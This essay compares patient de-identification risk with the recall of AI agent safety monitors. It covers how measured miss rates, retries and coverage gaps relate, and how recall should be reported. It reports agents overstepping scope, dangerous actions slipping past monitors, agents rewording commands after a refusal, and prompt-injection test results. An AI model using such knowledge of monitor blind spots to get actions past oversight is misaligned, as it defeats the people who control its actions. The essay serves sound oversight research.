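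By this measure, the share of leaking documents fell from 27.1% to 0.1% at a miss rate of 0.1%. At a miss rate of 5%, it fell only from 94.2% to 57.7%, because the average document contained about 20 missed identifiers, too many for the surrogates to hide. The measure defines what counts as hidden, though, and the researchers say it still needs testing against people and parrot attacks. Changing names also makes a note harder to follow. The changes had little effect on the modern language models the researchers tried, but an older program became worse at telling whether a condition belonged to the patient or to someone else.

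Surrogates can't hide a story that identifies a patient by itself. Osborne and colleagues describe an experiment that used short descriptions of 20 celebrities. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, identified 73% of the originals. After standard replacement it identified none at first, but 69% once the experimenters improved its instructions. Most patients are much less recognisable than celebrities, but today's models are far more capable than GPT-3.

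Meldau and colleagues decided against using surrogates in the Yellow Card reports because readers who saw what looked like real names would worry, and because the method would be hard to explain to everyone who received a report. A surrogate can also match a real person by accident. *Use of "Hidden in Plain Sight" de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data* (Farrow, Wilde and colleagues, 2022) found 94 such matches among 169,964 Scottish patients (0.06%). In 85 of them, only the gender, date of birth and postcode matched.

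### Restricting who can read the text

The remaining factor is access, which British hospitals increasingly control by keeping research data in secure environments. Ford and colleagues compare these to a reference library rather than a lending library. Researchers need an approved project, training and an agreement signed by their employer. They work inside the hospital's system, which can stop them from bringing in other data to match against the records. The hospital can withdraw access at any time.

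Access differs from the other factors because it applies to the whole collection at once. Take 100,000 patients with one record each, and assume that 20% of the records contain a leak, that an attacker would recognise the leak in 30% of those, and that there is a 1% chance of an attacker getting in:

100,000 × 20% × 30% × 1% = 60 patients

Sixty is the correct average, but it isn't a likely outcome. The risk is again clustered, this time across a whole hospital, so the attacker has a 99% chance of finding nobody and a 1% chance of finding 6,000 people.

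Ford and colleagues argue that harm to patients is rare in practice. They know of no case in the UK of anybody identifying or harming a patient through shared health data. They also cite a US study of more than 90 million health records lost to leaks and hackers between 2019 and 2021, which found no instance of re-identification or harm. But most of those records came from hospitals' internal servers or emails, so many presumably had names in them already, and it is hard to believe that nobody was harmed. More likely, researchers have no good way to trace a later fraud or embarrassment back to a particular leak.

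### What the law accepts

US law doesn't demand perfect recall. Besides the Safe Harbor list, HHS allows a hospital to rely on an expert, who must determine and document that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS says the risk left by either route "is not zero". Because the test refers to an anticipated recipient, the expert can consider who will have access to the data. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information*, the guidance sets no explicit numerical level for "very small".

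Organisations have set their own limits on re-identification risk. Scaiano and colleagues report that a common limit is a 20% chance of identifying any single record, which comes from an old rule against publishing tables that show groups of fewer than five people. Public releases often use stricter limits of 9% or 5%. The researchers tested their own method on 120 notes from the University of Michigan and estimated a risk of 0.74% from direct identifiers, which they judged acceptable.

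These limits apply to each record and don't fall as the collection grows. With a million such records, each about a different patient, a risk of 0.74% per record would lead to an expected 7,400 identifications. The true number should be lower, because the method cautiously assumes that an attacker who recognises any direct identifier can identify the patient. But a release could meet any of these limits and still expose many people.

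Multiplying factors can also make a poor program look good. In an example from Scaiano and colleagues, a program fully protects only 40% of records, but the calculated risk is just 6% if surrogates hide nine leaks in ten. They didn't trust this result, because surrogates may hide a smaller share of leaks when there are so many. Their method therefore counts the protection from surrogates only when recall is high, at least 90% for direct identifiers. Simulations by Osborne and colleagues support that caution.

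### A billion agent actions

For monitors, the first formula needs a base rate that nobody has published. OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, of which its monitor denied seven, allows a rough estimate under three assumptions:

- Other agents behave like those in the snapshot, so a billion actions would lead to 700,000 denials.
- Some fixed share of the denials is correct.
- The monitor's recall is either 90%, OpenAI's result on invented overeager actions, or 83%, Anthropic's result for its own monitor on real ones.

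If the monitor correctly denied a certain number of dangerous actions, we can work out how many it missed:

misses = correct denials × miss rate ÷ recall

| Share of denials that were correct | Misses at 90% recall | Misses at 83% recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75,000 | 143,000 |
| Half | 38,000 | 72,000 |
| One in ten | 7,500 | 14,000 |

The table is only a guide to the order of magnitude, because a sample of seven denials is so small that every figure could be less than half as large or twice as large. Even so, a billion actions would probably include thousands of misses. The number would fall to hundreds only if a very low share of the denials were correct.

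The table also leaves out dangerous actions that never reach the monitor. If coverage were 80%, there would be another 194,000 of these on top of the 75,000 misses in the top left cell. Many of the unmonitored actions would do less damage, because OpenAI's agents take unreviewed actions inside a sandbox.

### Three attempts at the same result

A blocked agent can try again, and Claude Code allows up to three refusals in a row before the user takes over. At a recall of 83%, if the monitor judged each attempt independently, the chance that at least one of three would pass is:

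1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

If the monitor always gave the same verdict on the same kind of action, retrying would not help the agent, and the chance of getting a dangerous action past the monitor would stay at 17%. When an agent repeats itself, the true chance is probably between that figure and the one for independent verdicts. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor always misses 10% of dangerous actions and has a 7.8% chance of missing each of the others on any given attempt. Its recall is still 83%, but at least one of three attempts gets past it about 29% of the time.

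Some evidence suggests that a monitor's verdicts on the same action can vary considerably between runs. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's monitor three times on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, it missed 10 on the second pass and 16 on the third, so at least six of the 14 actions it blocked on the second pass got through on the third. Those actions came from deliberately vague requests, so verdicts on clearly dangerous commands are probably steadier.

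The figure could be higher than 43%, because Claude Code tells the agent why the monitor refused an action. An agent that rewords its command to meet the objection may be more likely to succeed on its second attempt than on its first. De-identification has no equivalent of this feedback.

The effect of retries on the overall miss rate depends on how often agents retry. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent found a safer route or asked the user after all seven denials, but with only seven cases, the true share of agents that retry could be as high as 41%. If one blocked agent in ten made two more attempts at the same dangerous result, and the verdicts were independent, the overall miss rate would rise only slightly, from 17% to just under 20%. For an agent that always made two more attempts when blocked, it would be 43%.

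A developer could reduce the risk by ending the session or asking the user after the first refusal of an irreversible action. This would interrupt more harmless work, but a limit of three refusals is hard to justify when a single missed action could destroy a company's data.

### What can stop a missed action from doing lasting harm

The medical formula has a rough equivalent for agents:

lasting harms = dangerous actions that get past the monitor × share that can take effect × share that nobody can undo

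Suppose a monitor misses 75,000 dangerous actions, permissions or a sandbox stop 80% of them from affecting anything important, and people can reverse 95% of the rest. About 750 would do lasting harm. The two percentages are invented, but they show how much these other protections could matter. Raising the monitor's recall from 90% to 95% would only halve the number of actions that do lasting harm, to about 375.

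Sandboxes and narrow permissions serve the same purpose for agents as restricted access does for medical notes. An agent that works on a copy of a database can't damage the original, and an agent with read-only credentials can't delete anything, regardless of how the monitor classifies its actions. As in the hospital's reference library, the company grants only the access one task requires and can revoke it. Backups, version control and a delay before permanent deletion make up the last factor, which has no good medical equivalent because nobody can make a reader forget a patient's name.

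It would be a mistake to measure each protection separately and multiply the results. Each factor in the formula by Ford and colleagues is conditional on the one before, so what matters is how often attackers recognise the identifiers that the program missed. The same applies to agents, whose protections often fail together. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught a smaller share of the commands that the monitor missed than of those it blocked. Permissions could also fail alongside the monitor, since a user who casually gives an agent an administrator's password may also write the kind of loose request that the monitor mistakes for consent. To find out how well a sandbox or a backup protects it, a company would have to test that protection on actions that the monitor had allowed.

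Developers of AI agents have no full equivalent of surrogates. A leaked name does harm only if someone notices it, so surrounding it with invented names makes it safer. Some of the harm agents cause also depends on someone noticing. A password in a log file does no damage until somebody finds it, and the company can change it before then. But a deleted database is gone whether or not anybody notices, and a million harmless actions around the deletion don't make it less serious. The same is true of a payment to the wrong account or a message that has already reached a customer.

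The argument that most misses do little harm is weaker when agents have access to something irreplaceable. For losses a company can absorb, the expected number of misses is the right figure to watch and a low average loss per miss is reassuring, but for a loss it couldn't survive, the chance of even one miss matters more. If a company's agents tried ten times in a year to delete its only copy of its customer records, a monitor with a recall of 83% would have an 84% chance of missing at least one attempt, assuming its verdicts were independent. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a recall of 99.9%, and no published test of a monitor on real actions has reported a recall close to that. The company could protect itself without improving the monitor by making a second copy of the records or removing the agents' permission to delete them.

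## How to report a monitor's recall

A monitor would have to catch every one of about 3,000 dangerous actions in a test to show with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 99.9%. Anthropic's set of real overeager actions contains 52. Test sets this small will probably remain common, because dangerous actions are rare. A small set is still useful if the developer reports the counts, explains where the cases came from and gives the range of recall that the counts support.

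### Nine misses in 52

Claude Code's monitor missed 17% of the 52 actions, or about nine. Another 52 actions from the same kind of session might have produced six misses or 13. A confidence interval shows how uncertain the miss rate is because of this chance variation. A method for calculating 95% intervals works properly if, over many samples, 95% of its intervals contain the true rate.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reported that most question-and-answer tests of language models still lacked error bars. The standard interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which puts the monitor's miss rate between 7% and 28%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this formula is wrong for small tests. In its simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The interval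 also has no width when a model gets every question right, so a monitor that caught all 52 actions would appear to have a miss rate of exactly zero.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is:

[k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] ÷ (n + z²)

Here k is the number of misses, n is the number of dangerous actions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Nine misses in 52 give (10.92 ± 5.68) ÷ 55.84, or a miss rate of 9% to 30%. No misses in 52 would give 0% to 7%.

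The monitor's recall on actions like these could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 91%. This range accounts for sampling error but not for unlabelled dangerous actions or differences between companies.

### Repeated runs are not new cases

The 6.6% miss rate of the monitor's first stage is probably an average over several runs, since no whole number of misses in 52 gives that rate. An average that rounds to 6.6% requires at least seven complete runs, which would have 24 misses in 364 verdicts.

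Readers need to know the number of runs, because a second verdict on the same action reveals little about other actions. The interval is 4% to 10% if the 364 verdicts are treated as separate cases, and 2% to 17% if they are treated as 52 cases. The right interval is between these, and closer to the wider one if the monitor's verdicts rarely change between runs.

Statisticians handle this with a design effect, which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains for text classifiers:

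design effect = 1 + ρ × (cases per group − 1)

effective sample size = number of cases ÷ design effect

The correlation ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, usually from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Groups can also arise without repeated runs. For example, if Anthropic's 52 actions came in pairs from 26 sessions, with a correlation of 0.5 within each pair, they would carry as much information as about 35 unrelated actions. The interval for the miss rate would widen from 9–30% to 8–33%.

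Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals for such data, and they knew of no convenient alternative. Anglin has since tested one, the Wilson formula, and its intervals were about right in her simulations when she used the effective sample size and also adjusted for the number of groups. Both methods require knowing which cases belong to the same group, and Anthropic hasn't published how many sessions its 52 actions came from.

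### No successes in 720 attempts

The difference between runs and cases is largest when a test finds no failures. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in July 2026 with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

If each attempt has the same chance of success, and n unrelated attempts all fail, the highest success rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is:

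upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

The bound is about 0.4% for 720 independent attempts and about 4% for 72. If an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, the ten repeats add almost no information, and 4% is the right bound for new scenarios of this kind. A correlation of 0.1 between repeats would give 0.8%, and a correlation of 0.5 would give 2.3%. The correlation can't be estimated from these data, because no attempt succeeded and the results therefore don't vary. A developer should report "0 of 72 scenarios, ten runs each" and give the cautious 4% bound.

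The figure for a competitor also omits how many scenarios the successful attacks came from. Attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Those 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42.

The zero also measures the whole system, including the agent's own resistance to attack and the program that scans incoming text. Even with permission checks turned off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the test gives hardly any evidence about the monitor's recall.

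The Codex results are more informative about its safeguards. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode, and switching to Auto-review mode prevented about 69% of those successes. But Auto-review adds a sandbox as well as the monitor, and the test can't separate their effects.

### How many actions someone has to label

The most direct way to measure recall is to take random actions from real traffic, have people label them all, and check which of the dangerous ones the monitor blocked. The cost depends on the base rate:

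actions to label = dangerous actions needed ÷ base rate

Anglin calculates how many positive cases a given margin of error requires. The table combines her figures for a recall of 85% with two possible base rates.

| Margin of error on recall | Dangerous actions needed | Actions to label if 1 in 1,000 is dangerous | If 1 in 10,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 points either way | 50 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
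| 5 points | 199 | 199,000 | 1,990,000 |
| 2.5 points | 786 | 786,000 | 7,860,000 |

Labelling 50,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take one person more than 400 hours, and the result would be no more precise than Anthropic's. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of that size would contain 50 dangerous actions on average, but it might contain fewer. To have a 95% chance of finding at least 50, the developer would need to label about 62,000 actions.

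### Sampling the actions a monitor allowed

A developer can get more from the same labelling by dividing the traffic into groups, called strata, and sampling the more suspicious ones more heavily. Each dangerous action in a sample then counts for several in the traffic:

estimated dangerous actions in a stratum = dangerous actions in the sample × stratum size ÷ sample size

A two-stage monitor like Claude Code's naturally divides actions into strata. In this invented example, a company's agents take a million actions in a month and people label 12,400 of them.

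| Stratum | Actions | Labelled | Dangerous in sample | Each counts for | Estimated dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 4,000 | 400 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Flagged by the first stage, released by the second | 80,000 | 4,000 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Allowed by the first stage | 316,000 | 4,000 | 1 | 79 | 79 |
| Never sent to the monitor | 600,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 150 | 0 |

The monitor blocked 600 of the estimated 779 dangerous actions it screened, so its recall was 77%. Ignoring the sampling weights would give 60 of 66, or 91%, which is too high because labellers checked one in ten blocked actions but only one in 79 of those the first stage allowed.

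A simple random sample of 12,400 actions would have contained only about ten dangerous ones, including two or three that the monitor had missed. The stratified sample contained 66, including six misses. The recall estimate is still far from precise, because it depends heavily on the single dangerous action in the third row. Finding one in a sample of 4,000 is compatible with there being anywhere from two to 440 in the whole stratum, so recall could be anywhere from 53% to 85% even if the other rows were exactly right.

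The last row determines coverage. None of the 4,000 actions checked was dangerous, but the zero-failure bound allows up to about 450 dangerous actions among the 600,000 in that stratum. At that upper limit, coverage would be 63% and end-to-end recall 49%.

More labels would help most in the two largest strata. The developer could also split these strata further, for example by separating commands that delete or send something from commands that only read. But it should still sample some actions that look entirely safe. If the developer used a second language model to choose which actions people label, and that model overlooked the same actions as the monitor, the sample would leave out the misses it was meant to find.

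### The elusion test

Lawyers have argued about this kind of sampling for years. In a US lawsuit, a company may have to hand over every relevant document among millions. Software ranks the documents so that people read only the ones most likely to be relevant. The company must then show that it hasn't missed too many relevant documents. In an elusion test, reviewers label a random sample of the documents that the software discarded.

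Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, define elusion as the share of discarded documents that were in fact relevant. They warn that an elusion of 3% doesn't mean a recall of 97%, because the two rates have different denominators:

recall = relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + elusion × documents discarded)

If a review discards 800,000 documents and 8,000 of them are relevant, elusion is 1%. Recall is 84% if the review found 42,000 relevant documents, but 20% if it found only 2,000.

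Elusion will nearly always look excellent for monitors because so few actions are dangerous. In the invented company above, only 0.05% of the actions that the monitor allowed were dangerous, although it missed 23% of the dangerous actions it saw. The lawyers' usual samples are also too small for monitors. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which measure elusion to within two percentage points, or 20,000 actions in a million allowed. Even if a sample of 2,399 contained nothing dangerous, the million could still include about 1,250 dangerous actions.

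A more serious weakness is that an elusion test samples only unread documents, so it misses relevant documents that reviewers wrongly rejected. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example with five million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and nobody read the other four million. A sample of the unread documents suggests a recall of 76%. Sampling all three groups and weighting the results gives 37%, because the reviewers had wrongly marked about 300,000 relevant documents as irrelevant.

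Those numbers are hypothetical, and the article's author has advised plaintiffs who wanted stricter tests. But a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave found the same problem in practice. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, an elusion test of a review of 45,004 documents indicated a recall of 100%, while a random sample of the whole collection gave 64%. The sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 53% to 74%. The study's reference labels were also imperfect, since the expert who had labelled the sample accepted ten more documents as relevant after seeing an AI tool's reasoning.

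In 2024 and 2025, US courts handling lawsuits over Uber and insulin prices rejected plans that relied only on an elusion test, which samples the unread documents. The courts also required samples of the documents that reviewers had marked relevant and irrelevant.

A two-stage monitor can hide misses in the same way, because its second stage, like the human reviewers, can reject something that the first stage correctly found. A tester who sampled only the actions that the first stage allowed would have estimated a miss rate of about 7% for Anthropic's monitor, when the full pipeline missed 17%. The sample has to cover every route by which an action can run, including user overrides and always-allow rules.

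### Testing until the result is good enough

Even a properly drawn sample can give a misleading figure if the developer keeps testing until it likes the result. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, prove this for document review. Review teams often check recall on the same labelled sample after every batch and stop as soon as the estimate reaches the target. On average, the true recall at that point is below the target, because the team is more likely to stop when the estimate is too high.

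A monitor with a true recall of 85% has a 19% chance of catching at least 90% of 52 fresh cases. If a developer tests five versions, all with this same recall, each on its own fresh set of 52 cases, the chance that at least one reaches 90% is about 65%. Reusing one set makes such lucky passes less frequent at first, but then the developer starts to fit the monitor's instructions to those 52 cases.

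The simplest remedy is to keep one set of cases for a single final test, as Apollo Research did when it withheld some of its attacks from Anthropic. Ahmadia and colleagues also advise legal teams to write down, before they begin, the target, the acceptable margin of error and the result that would trigger more work. A developer that did this could not quietly lower its target after seeing the score.

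### Estimating what two detectors both missed

Sampling is expensive because most allowed actions are harmless. Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, needs only the dangerous actions that two detectors have already caught. If the detectors' catches are unrelated, the share of detector A's catches that B also caught is an estimate of B's recall. The total follows from this:

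estimated total = caught by A × caught by B ÷ caught by both

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers allows a check, because the true number of dangerous commands is known. People blocked 143, the monitor blocked 937, and both blocked 137:

143 × 937 ÷ 137 ≈ 978

The estimate is 75 commands too low. It implies that people and the monitor together missed 35 commands instead of 110, and that the monitor's recall is 96% instead of 89%. This happened because people tended to catch the same commands as the monitor, so the commands they caught were an unusually easy sample. An ordinary 95% interval for recall would run from 91% to 98%, which excludes the true value. More data of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

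Capture–recapture is therefore most useful as a warning. When two detectors share blind spots, the estimate is too low, so a developer can treat it as a rough minimum for the number of dangerous actions. The estimate will be more accurate if the detectors work in very different ways, such as a monitor that reads commands before they run and a record of files that people later had to restore from backup. Someone must also confirm that each catch was dangerous. In the experiment, every planted command was dangerous, but in ordinary traffic false alarms would distort all three counts.

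### What an alarm is worth

Even a precise estimate of recall doesn't settle whether a monitor is worth using. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, make this argument about a different kind of monitor, one that predicts when an agent is going to fail at its task and restarts it. An alarm is useful only if the fresh attempt has a good chance of succeeding:

change in success rate = (1 − q) × recall × p − q × false-positive rate × (1 − p)

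Here q is the chance that the agent would have succeeded if left alone, and p is the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed with the remaining budget. If half of all runs would succeed when left alone, a monitor that catches 90% of failing runs and wrongly stops 10% of successful ones is 90% accurate, whatever the value of p. If a fresh attempt never succeeds, the monitor lowers the success rate by five percentage points. If a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time, the monitor raises the success rate by 35 points.

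A similar calculation applies to a monitor that blocks dangerous actions:

value per action = base rate × recall × harm prevented by a correct block − (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate × cost of a wrongful block

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and Anthropic's figures of 83% recall and 0.4% false positives, the monitor is worth using if a correct block prevents, on average, at least about five times as much harm as a wrongful block causes. Most developers would accept that ratio. But the harm prevented depends on what the agent does after the block. If half of all correctly blocked agents achieved the same dangerous result by another route, that result would have to be about ten times as harmful as a wrongful block for the monitor to be worth using. So a developer should report what happened after each correct block in its test, as well as the number of correct blocks.

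Jain and Vedam also guard against reading too much into small samples. Their audit calculates separate intervals for the success rates of continuing and restarting. It recommends an action only if the intervals don't overlap, and otherwise abstains. They applied it to 130 recorded runs of coding agents, with five runs for each combination of task and model. Restarting after 16 steps had seemed to raise one model's success rate by 2.3 points, but the whole gain came from a single failed run. The audit abstained in all 103 comparisons that had any data.

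This doesn't show that restarting and continuing are equally good, because the audit is deliberately cautious and five runs are very few. The study also covered only 19 programming tasks from one project and didn't test a real monitor. Still, its treatment of multiple comparisons applies directly to reports of recall by category. Under the audit's rules, it takes 42 failures in a row to show that a success rate is below 10% when that is the only comparison, and 90 when there are 156 comparisons. A developer that publishes 20 separate 95% intervals should expect about one of them to exclude the true value.

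### A template, filled in for Claude Code

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a monitor's recall. The entries are for the version of Claude Code's monitor that Anthropic described in March 2026. The intervals are Wilson intervals calculated from Anthropic's percentages.

| Item to report | Claude Code's monitor, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Claude Sonnet 4.6, two stages; software version and test date not published |
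| Unit counted | One proposed action; a chain of joined commands counts as one |
| Source of dangerous actions | Employees' sessions in which the employee refused the action or a later check flagged it |
| Misses and total | 17% of 52, or about nine; exact count not published |
| 95% interval for the miss rate | 9% to 30% |
| Runs per case, and sessions the cases came from | Not published |
| Coverage | Not published |
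| End-to-end recall | Unknown without coverage |
| Recall by category | 94.3% on 1,000 synthetic data thefts (interval 93% to 96%); no breakdown of the 52 real actions |
| Recall by severity | Not published |
| False-positive rate at the same setting | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions (interval 0.3% to 0.5%) |
| Label checks | Number of labellers and their agreement not published |

The false-positive rate must come from the same setting as the recall. Otherwise, a developer could combine the first stage's recall of 93% with the full pipeline's false-positive rate of 0.4%, though no version of the monitor achieved both. Checking the labels can affect the false-positive rate as well as the recall. If 10 of the 10,000 real actions were dangerous and nobody had noticed, about eight of the 40 apparent false positives would have been correct blocks.

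The version tested and the date are easy to report and soon matter. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205 before auto mode became the default on every plan, so many users have never run the version that produced the result of zero in 720.

Anthropic could probably fill several of the gaps, such as the exact count, the number of runs and the number of sessions, from records it already has. Measuring coverage and severity would take new work, but outsiders have already published enough detail to show that coverage can be measured. Ji and colleagues describe their 253 actions fully enough to separate the monitor's recall from its coverage. More of the table would be blank for OpenAI's monitor, because Trębacz and colleagues report a recall of 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions but not the number of cases, so nobody outside the company can calculate an interval.

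With only 52 cases, a breakdown by category would have many rows like "one of two caught". A developer should still publish these rows, as counts instead of percentages, because they would at least show which kinds of harm the test barely covered. Readers can't see that from a pooled recall.

### Would the figures help attackers?

A company might object that a table of recall by category shows attackers which thefts the monitor is most likely to miss. If the monitor catches 98% of uploads to unknown servers but only 60% of passwords hidden in web addresses, a thief who reads the table will hide passwords in web addresses.

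This is a good reason to withhold some details, but it applies to little of the template. Counts, intervals, the number of sessions, label checks and dates are almost useless to an attacker. Agents that overstep in good faith don't look for gaps in the monitor, so recall on overeager actions is also fairly safe to publish, even by category.

Attackers can already learn much of the rest. OpenAI has made Auto-review open source, and Trębacz and colleagues state publicly that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Anyone with Claude Code can print the monitor's default rules. A determined attacker could also run hundreds of trial attacks to measure the weak spots. An ordinary customer deciding whether to give an agent access to a live database has neither the time nor the skill to do that. Keeping the figures secret would therefore hurt customers more than serious attackers,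 although it might slow down casual attackers.

The danger is in publishing low recall figures for narrow categories of deliberate attack, and the text of attacks that worked. Developers could handle these as software companies handle security flaws, by fixing the weakness first and publishing afterwards. Until then, they could publish recall for broad groups such as data theft and destruction, and show the finer breakdown to outside auditors and to customers who agree to keep it confidential. Ahmadia and colleagues similarly advise lawyers to document enough to explain the process without disclosing more than necessary. A developer that withholds results for a category for security reasons should still list the category as withheld, so that readers don't assume nobody tested it.
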